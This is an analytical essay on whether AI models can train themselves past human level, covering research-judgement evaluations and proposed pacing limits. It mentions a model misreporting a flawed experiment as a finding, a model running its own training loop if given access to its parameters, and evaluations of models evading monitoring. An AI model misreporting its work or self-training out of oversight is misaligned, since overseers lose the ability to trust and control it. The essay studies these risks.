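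Tuning a model and interpreting the results are different skills, though both use the same scores. Suppose the order of the problems has no effect, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the researcher tries 50 settings with sorted problems but runs the random order only once, her best sorted run will beat the random one by more than 2 points on average. Training that rewards the highest score would teach a model to find and report that run, but not to notice that the comparison is unfair.

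The choice of research question is even harder to reward, because a researcher learns only how the project she chose turned out, not what the ones she rejected would have found.

Besides causing delay, long experiments use a lot of computing power. If each experiment takes eight hours on one processor, 100,000 rewarded attempts take 800,000 processor-hours, about twice what Khatri and colleagues used for their whole study of training curves. Checking the same number of attempts at a coding exercise with a one-minute test takes about 1,700 hours.

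Training might still improve performance on the tasks in the lower rows of the table. Skills learned on checkable tasks could carry over to them, or developers could make research itself the training task.

### Does skill carry over?

Some of what a model learns from mathematics should be useful elsewhere. A habit of rechecking suspicious results would help it notice that the researcher had run the random order only once. But a model can't learn from contest problems which ideas tend to work in machine learning.

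In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They compared more than 20 open reasoning models on science questions, planning, code and following instructions. Most models that did well in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. Because those models differ in many ways, the researchers then ran a controlled test, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. This is encouraging for self-training, which relies on reinforcement learning from the model's own attempts.

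How well the skill transfers seems to depend on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in six subjects for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. Training on other subjects readily improved the model's performance in mathematics, code and science, but the model needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The researchers connect this to pretraining, which includes far more text about the first three subjects.

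It isn't obvious which group research judgement belongs to. Pretraining text contains many research papers but very little about the failed experiments and abandoned ideas that preceded them. A model trained almost entirely on successes may be able to identify a good finished project but still be poor at choosing which project to start.

The results from self-play systems are also mixed. Absolute Zero's training on code carried over to mathematics, but LURE's training on invented family trees hardly carried over.

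The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly all the tasks used to measure transfer also have checkable answers. A model that gets better at physics questions after training on algebra has transferred its skill from one checkable subject to another. None of these studies tested whether the training also made models better at choosing what to investigate.

Weston and Foerster think that general training gives models some of the skills of a research collaborator, but that skills improve further when developers target them. They cite coding, which improved after developers put a great deal of work into it. This is two practitioners' observation in a position paper, not a measurement, but it suggests that developers who want good research judgement shouldn't rely on general training alone.

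A defender of the fifth premise could reply that judgement matters less when a model can run many experiments. If an expert's ideas work one time in five and a model's work one time in fifty, the model will find as many good ideas if it tests ten times as many. This reply is somewhat plausible in fields where an experiment is a short computer run. However, writing code faster doesn't reduce the computation that each experiment uses, and the argument assumes that the model can tell which ideas worked. With 50 ideas and noisy scores, that requires the same skill at interpreting results that training on the score didn't teach.

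### Training models to predict results

A developer can hide the results of thousands of published experiments and train a model to predict them. This gives a quick and fairly objective reward for something close to scientific judgement.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 171 neuroscientists at telling a real abstract from a copy with altered results. The models picked the real one 81 percent of the time on average, and the experts 63 percent. Further training on neuroscience papers raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model by about 3 percentage points. The comparison shows that models can pick up patterns in a field that its specialists miss, though choosing between two results is easier than predicting one without being given options.

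In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two ideas from machine learning papers would score higher on a set of benchmarks, a task closer to the choice a researcher faces. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas, gave it a tool for looking up papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after its pretraining data ended.

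| Who predicted | Ideas | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | Full test set | 77% |
| OpenAI's o3, without this training | Full test set | No better than guessing |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | Language-processing ideas | 64.4% |
| 25 human experts | Language-processing ideas | 48.9% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The o3 result is evidence against relying on skills from other domains to carry over to research. OpenAI had trained o3 heavily by reinforcement learning, and it was among the best models of its time at mathematics and code, yet it could not tell which research idea would do better. A few thousand relevant examples then taught this skill to a model without o3's reinforcement learning. Later general models may be better at it, so the result is evidence about models in 2025 rather than of a permanent limit.

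The experts did no better than chance, so a model can pass human level on this task by doing only slightly better than guessing. The last row is the most relevant to a research loop, because a loop has to choose among ideas that nobody has tried. Given two such ideas, the trained model would pick the better one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. That would save a laboratory some wasted experiments, but if the model systematically preferred a fashionable kind of idea, a loop that trained on its choices would reinforce the preference.

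The training examples came from papers that people wrote, so they count as new human data. A system that ran its own experiments could produce such examples without people, but it would need the computation already described.

### Training models to have ideas

Predicting which of two ideas will win is useful only if someone supplies good ideas. Goel and colleagues trained a model on research plans, using criteria taken from papers. Experts preferred the plans it produced, but nobody carried them out. Two studies of the same research field show how much can change when someone carries out research plans.

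In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had more than 100 language-processing researchers write ideas and review them alongside a language model's ideas, without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. When other experts reviewed the papers, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

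Expert opinion of an untested idea is therefore a poor reward, at least in this field. The experts' errors systematically favoured the model's ideas over the human ones, so training a model on their opinions would probably have produced ideas that sounded even better but worked no more often. Testing the ideas was a better check, but it took more than 4,300 hours of expert work to get 43 results, far too few to train a model by reinforcement learning.

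Computers can do that work for some kinds of project. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues built a system that turns a model's idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the score. They applied it to speeding up a small language model's pretraining and improving its later training. An evolutionary search, which kept the better ideas and had a model vary them, raised the later-training score from 48.0 to 69.4 percent and cut pretraining time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes.

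Reinforcement learning on the same scores was less successful. It improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model settled on simple ideas that reliably worked. In the researcher example, such a model might learn to suggest small changes to the learning rate and never suggest sorting the problems. Rewarding rare high scores more heavily, as TTT-Discover did, might help here too, but TTT-Discover's success on single problems doesn't show that a model can learn to have better ideas in general.

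Training on the more mechanical parts of research has gone better. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on nine machine learning tasks, in which an agent edits code, runs it and tries to improve a score. The trained model outperformed an agent based on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. These tasks belong in the second row of the table because someone else has already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

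A loop that set its own research projects would face the difficulties of both setting its own problems and grading its own work. Weston and Foerster list both as unsolved. The published experiments each avoid most of these difficulties by fixing the question in advance.

### What current models can do

Recent tests of finished models show which research skills developers have produced, by whatever method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's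 coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

Figures for very long tasks are less certain than those for short ones, because few people are available to spend days on a test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test, included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take them.

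In a smaller pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This is a large practical difference between two model generations on a tuning task, where success is measured by how fast the script runs.

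METR also tested judgement by having models design new evaluations of AI systems, which its researchers scored, and grade philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded arguments less well than people did. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful to the staff. Either way, the models are improving at judgement, but from a much lower level than in coding.

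OpenAI describes its own research similarly. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the example project, the intern could write the sorting program and run the comparison once the researcher asked for them.

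OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, measured where its coding agents were strong and where they were uneven. The agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Inference code either works or doesn't, so that failure rate doesn't fit a simple ranking of tasks by how easily they can be checked. A model can fail because a system is large and intricate, even when there is an exact way to check its work.

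### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In its October round of tests, the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent meant that it could hand the task over to the model.

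*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

An AI can run an experiment and still misinterpret the results. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The program ran correctly and would have passed an automatic test of its code, but a researcher would have wondered why so many answers were blank.

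*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

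There were no passes partly because of how Epoch chose its tasks. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The average scores and the kinds of mistakes are therefore more informative than the number of passes.

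### Why both sets of results can be right

METR found that models usually match or beat skilled people, while Epoch found that models never meet its standard. Much of the difference comes from what counts as success. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but an employer who has to redo half the work hasn't saved much. Epoch requires work to meet every criterion. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 82 percent of the time, independently, it meets all ten only 14 percent of the time. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but a model can still be good at most parts of a job and rarely finish a whole job to standard.

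The size of the gap depends on the success rate and the tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios could be far off, because Naam estimated performance on METR's tasks from a general index of ability. Even if the ratios were much smaller, a long horizon on tidy tasks would be weak evidence of how long a model can work unaided inside a laboratory.

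Tasks also differ in whether a model can measure which of its attempts is best, which matters directly for self-training. A model that is speeding up a program can time each version and keep the fastest, so ten attempts give a better result than one. A model drafting a research article has no such measurement and must judge the drafts itself. If it rates its own work above better work by people, extra drafts do little good, and its ratings give it no reason to write them.

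Song and colleagues measured this gap between generating and checking. The gap is wide on optimisation tasks, so more computation helps, and the better attempts can become training data. But the models seem to have little or no gap on Epoch's research tasks. If so, a loop that selected research drafts by the model's own preference would train it to write more of what it already writes.

The gap may widen as models improve, as it did for sudoku when Song and colleagues tested larger models. METR's results on judgement tasks are consistent with that, but they could also reflect new human data, if developers paid experts to write or grade thousands of examples of good research.

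### What tests of finished models leave open

As with the theorems of 2026, outsiders can't tell how much of a newer model's research skill comes from training on its own output, because its developer may also have changed its size, pretraining text, human examples or tools. So comparing two commercial models doesn't test whether a model of fixed size can train itself to do better research.

Even when outside evaluators get close access to a company, the public may not see the evidence they rely on. METR spent time inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Newsroom America reports that METR concluded the pace of progress may have doubled. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.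 METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with the full version could not be sure what caused the acceleration.

A direct test would take two copies of the same model and train one on mathematics and coding problems that it set for itself, with automatic checks and no new human data. Both copies would then propose and carry out research projects with the same tools and amount of computation, and experts would judge the finished work without knowing which copy had produced it. Huan and colleagues did part of this by holding the starting model constant, but they measured success on ordinary tests. Si and colleagues had experts judge completed projects but did not vary the training. Combining these methods would be expensive, since 43 projects alone took thousands of hours, but a company whose agents can already run most of the experiments could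 do it for much less.

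## Whether an AI held near human level would stay there

A cap on a language model's size limits how many parameters it has, but not their values. Suppose a company has a model at roughly human level and agrees never to build a larger one. The company can still have the model set itself problems, train it on the attempts that pass a check, and repeat. If the five premises hold, the model passes human level without gaining any parameters.

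OpenAI's recent models are good evidence that an AI can become more capable while its size stays fixed. According to the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. This was not a closed loop, because OpenAI could add human-written problems, answers and ratings along the way. o3 also reasons for much longer than GPT-4o before it answers, so part of the gain comes from computation at the time of use.

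Anyone who downloads or steals a model's parameters can continue its training, not just the company that built it. Absolute Zero and R-Zero both trained models that other companies had released. A model could also run the loop itself if it had access to its own parameters, the training software and enough processors. Companies are moving towards giving models some of that access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

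The model would probably improve most in mathematics and programming, so it would still count as roughly human level on an average that gives those subjects little weight. A single training run would also level off, but Khatri and colleagues raised the plateau by changing how they trained. A company under a size cap would have good reason to look for more such changes.

### What would have to be limited

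To hold a model's ability in place, a rule would have to interrupt the loop itself.

| Limit on | What it would prevent | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Building a larger network | The size of released models, but often not of private ones |
| Further training | Any change to the parameters | Little, because generating practice answers looks much like serving customers |
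| Feeding results back | Training on the product of long searches or many attempts | Almost nothing without records of the training data |
| Access to checkers | Rewards for new answers | Which public checkers exist, but not a company's private judges and tests |

A ban on further training would be the most direct way to hold an AI near human level, but it would also stop a company from correcting a model's faults. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computation that companies spend on making models more capable, while letting them spend the rest on safety and some other work. They want a definition that companies can't escape by renaming their projects, so they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Self-training makes the boundary hard to draw, because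 a model that practises finding errors in its own programs becomes both safer to use and better at programming.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computation as negligible. This assumption is reasonable for frontier language models, which use a lot of computation on each attempt at a hard task. It is less safe for narrow abilities, since Ataraxos surpassed the best human Stratego player after a few thousand dollars of training.

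Limits on feeding results back into training are even harder to enforce from outside, because whether a computation amplifies the model depends entirely on what the company does with the result afterwards. When a model thinks for an hour about a customer's question, its parameters stay the same if the company deletes the result, but the hour becomes an amplification step if the company stores the result and trains on it.

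Anthropic has adopted a mild version of such a limit. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. If each round of improvement takes 60 days, the wait slows the loop by about a fifth. If a round takes a week, the wait cuts the loop to a third of its speed, so the rule matters more as the loop gets faster. But its effect depends on what counts as a new model, because reinforcement learning can update the parameters thousands of times before a company would call the result new.

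Nobody could realistically restrict access to exact checkers such as Lean and Python, which are free and run on a laptop. A rule could cover the learned judges and simulated tasks that companies build for themselves, and an inspector could count them. Anthropic has several thousand training environments for reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). But the count would be a poor measure of how much a model could learn from them.

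Checking most of these limits therefore requires an inspector inside the company. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its own risk assessors have. It has also started to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The breakdown of computing power comes closest to revealing a self-training loop, but a total for post-training would not separate training on model-generated data from training on human-written data.

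Companies will also want to keep the details secret. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions freely even though Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence. That arrangement might be enough to enforce a limit, because the public mainly needs to know whether the company complied, though the public would have to trust the inspector.

### The argument over what Go showed

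If a model starts to pass human level, people may have years to respond or only weeks. AlphaGo Zero revived a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky expected this to happen through an AI improving its own design. Hanson expected slower progress, spread over many companies, because general ability would need a vast amount of specialised knowledge and many separate tools.

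In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind made a stronger player without using any of it. The design was simple, and it came from one laboratory without a market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, computer Go had gone from having no program that could challenge a professional to play far above human level, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that if progress depended on slowly accumulated knowledge, even a narrow case should not have looked like this.

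In a reply the same month, Hanson argued that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than anyone can, but neither ability brought them close to general intelligence. He saw AlphaGo Zero as a valuable new tool of this kind and expected general ability to need a great many more.

Mathematics has since moved about as fast as Go did. DeepMind's programs fell one point short of a gold medal at the Olympiad in July 2024, and 28 months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is a far broader field than Go, so Hanson's reply that little can be learned from one narrow game is much weaker here. But the models built on human mathematics instead of discarding it, so Hanson was right that accumulated knowledge would matter, though he did not expect one general design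 to absorb so much of it so quickly. He was also closer to the truth about whether a single project would pull away from everyone else. OpenAI released its 372 results in October 2026, and its rival Anthropic announced the Riemann proof the next month.

Paul Christiano, by contrast, expected general AI to advance in smaller jumps than Go did, because the field is valuable and crowded. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds a machine that does something extremely well, someone usually builds one that does it slightly less well, especially when many people are competing to build it. Go was a small field with little money until DeepMind arrived with far more computation and staff than anyone before, so a large jump there is less surprising.

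The overall record since then fits this fairly well. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of general ability grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but no single model scored far above the trend.

Particular abilities have surprised Christiano more. In a bet published in 2022, he gave an AI about an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. OpenAI's model reached that level in 2025. This is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he thought the result twice as likely as Christiano did, which shifts the odds between their forecasts by a factor of two.

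Gradual progress can also be fast. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR measured, it grows tenfold in a year without a sudden jump. A laboratory waiting for such a jump to warn it could miss the moment when its model passes human level on the tasks that matter.

### Learning from experience, or improving together

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, based on the idea that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. He and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, explained the reasoning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that good human data in mathematics, programming and science is running out, and that it cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. An AI that imitated the thinking of people a few centuries ago would have inherited their mistakes about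 physics and needed experiments to correct them.

Silver and Sutton therefore want systems that act over months or years and learn from what happens. A health assistant, for example, might take its reward from a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, whereas most current systems rely on a person's opinion of their advice. People would still influence the reward, but a little of their feedback would guide a large amount of learning. If the user complained of a sore knee, the system could give less weight to steps.

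On this view, a learner would pass human level and keep improving. Silver and Sutton accept that such systems would give people fewer chances to step in, but they also expect progress to be slowed by the time that experiments in the physical world take. A year-long drug trial would still take a year if a superhuman system designed it. This limit doesn't apply in mathematics or programming, where answers can be checked in seconds and AI has advanced furthest. It would also weaken in any field where simulations became good enough to replace experiments.

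In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster argue that developers should build and test models as research partners that work with people at every stage of a project. They expect people and models to find important advances sooner together than a model would alone, because the two have different weaknesses. They also expect the people who take part to understand the research and notice when it is becoming dangerous. Co-improvement doesn't limit how capable the model can become, since both partners are supposed to improve.

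Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann proof is a good example of what they have in mind. But most of OpenAI's October results needed only a single prompt, so people may soon have little to add on problems that are already clearly stated. They can contribute more by choosing questions and noticing when a result makes no sense.

The proposal is weakest once people begin to slow the loop down. A company that expected its rivals to leave people out would be tempted to do the same, so partnership would then need a rule to protect it. Requiring a person's approval would not be enough, because someone who signs off on work she can't follow has no control over the process.

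### A limit based on predicting text

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their call for limits on AI relative to people on 30 November 2026. Landymore reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable. Eight days before the call, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a measure for such limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so developers should track how well their models predict such text.

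Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects major new abilities when log-perplexity (the pretraining loss) falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what those abilities will be.

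A limit on perplexity is hard to convert into a limit relative to people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predict the next token of text better than people do, so by this measure AI passed human level years ago. Nobody can tell in advance which abilities a model will have at a given loss, either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

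The larger problem is that the loss is measured before self-training starts. If a developer runs ten rounds of expert iteration on a base model with a loss of 0.70, the base model's loss is still 0.70, however much the trained model has improved. Measuring the finished model's loss wouldn't help, because a model that has learned to write better proofs than people do may predict human proofs less well. Its loss could get worse while its mathematics improved.

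Pachocki listed this among the weaknesses of his own proposal, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made it central to his reply in December. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan pointed out that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model. He also argued that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

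Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He fitted a line to data from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

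Progress under a cap could be faster or slower than Ivanov's rate. It could be faster because companies would move people and computation from pretraining to post-training. OpenAI gained the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in about 11 months, which would take about three years at Ivanov's rate (assuming that Anthropic's scale matches Epoch's). It could be slower because developers of open models can now train on the output of stronger closed ones, and they would lose that help if a cap held the strongest models back. Ivanov is unsure whether the trend applies to closed models at the frontier.

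A cap on pretraining would still slow a self-training loop somewhat, because reinforcement learning achieves more when it starts from a better base model. The cap would also now hold back actual progress in pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining, but that the loss has fallen sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

A cap on pretraining leaves open how far post-training can improve today's base models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that these models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a researcher could then find ways to build smarter systems that stay within the cap. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the weak results on research judgement suggest that it would be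 harder than it was for mathematics. But the cap is safe only if the gains from post-training soon run out, and several companies are testing how far those gains go as fast as they can.

Companies could also manipulate the measurement. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable it is. Larsen and colleagues use this example to argue for auditors who can read the training code and data, since a real attempt would be less obvious. Even honest figures are hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 182, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing by the number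 of characters instead would remove this difference.

Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite these faults, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could add other limits later. They worry most about overhang, meaning improvements that build up unused while a limit is in force and take effect all at once when someone lifts or breaks it. Leaving the self-training loop open helps a little here, since developers would use their post-training gains as they found them. A wider limit that also stopped self-training would restrict ability more, but could leave a larger backlog of unused improvements.

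Kaplan would also measure the finished models, tracking their overall ability, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures would detect improvement from self-training, whatever data it used. But a test result applies only to the model's parameters at the time and the amount of thinking time the testers allowed. If the developer keeps training the model or lets it think for longer, someone has to test it again.
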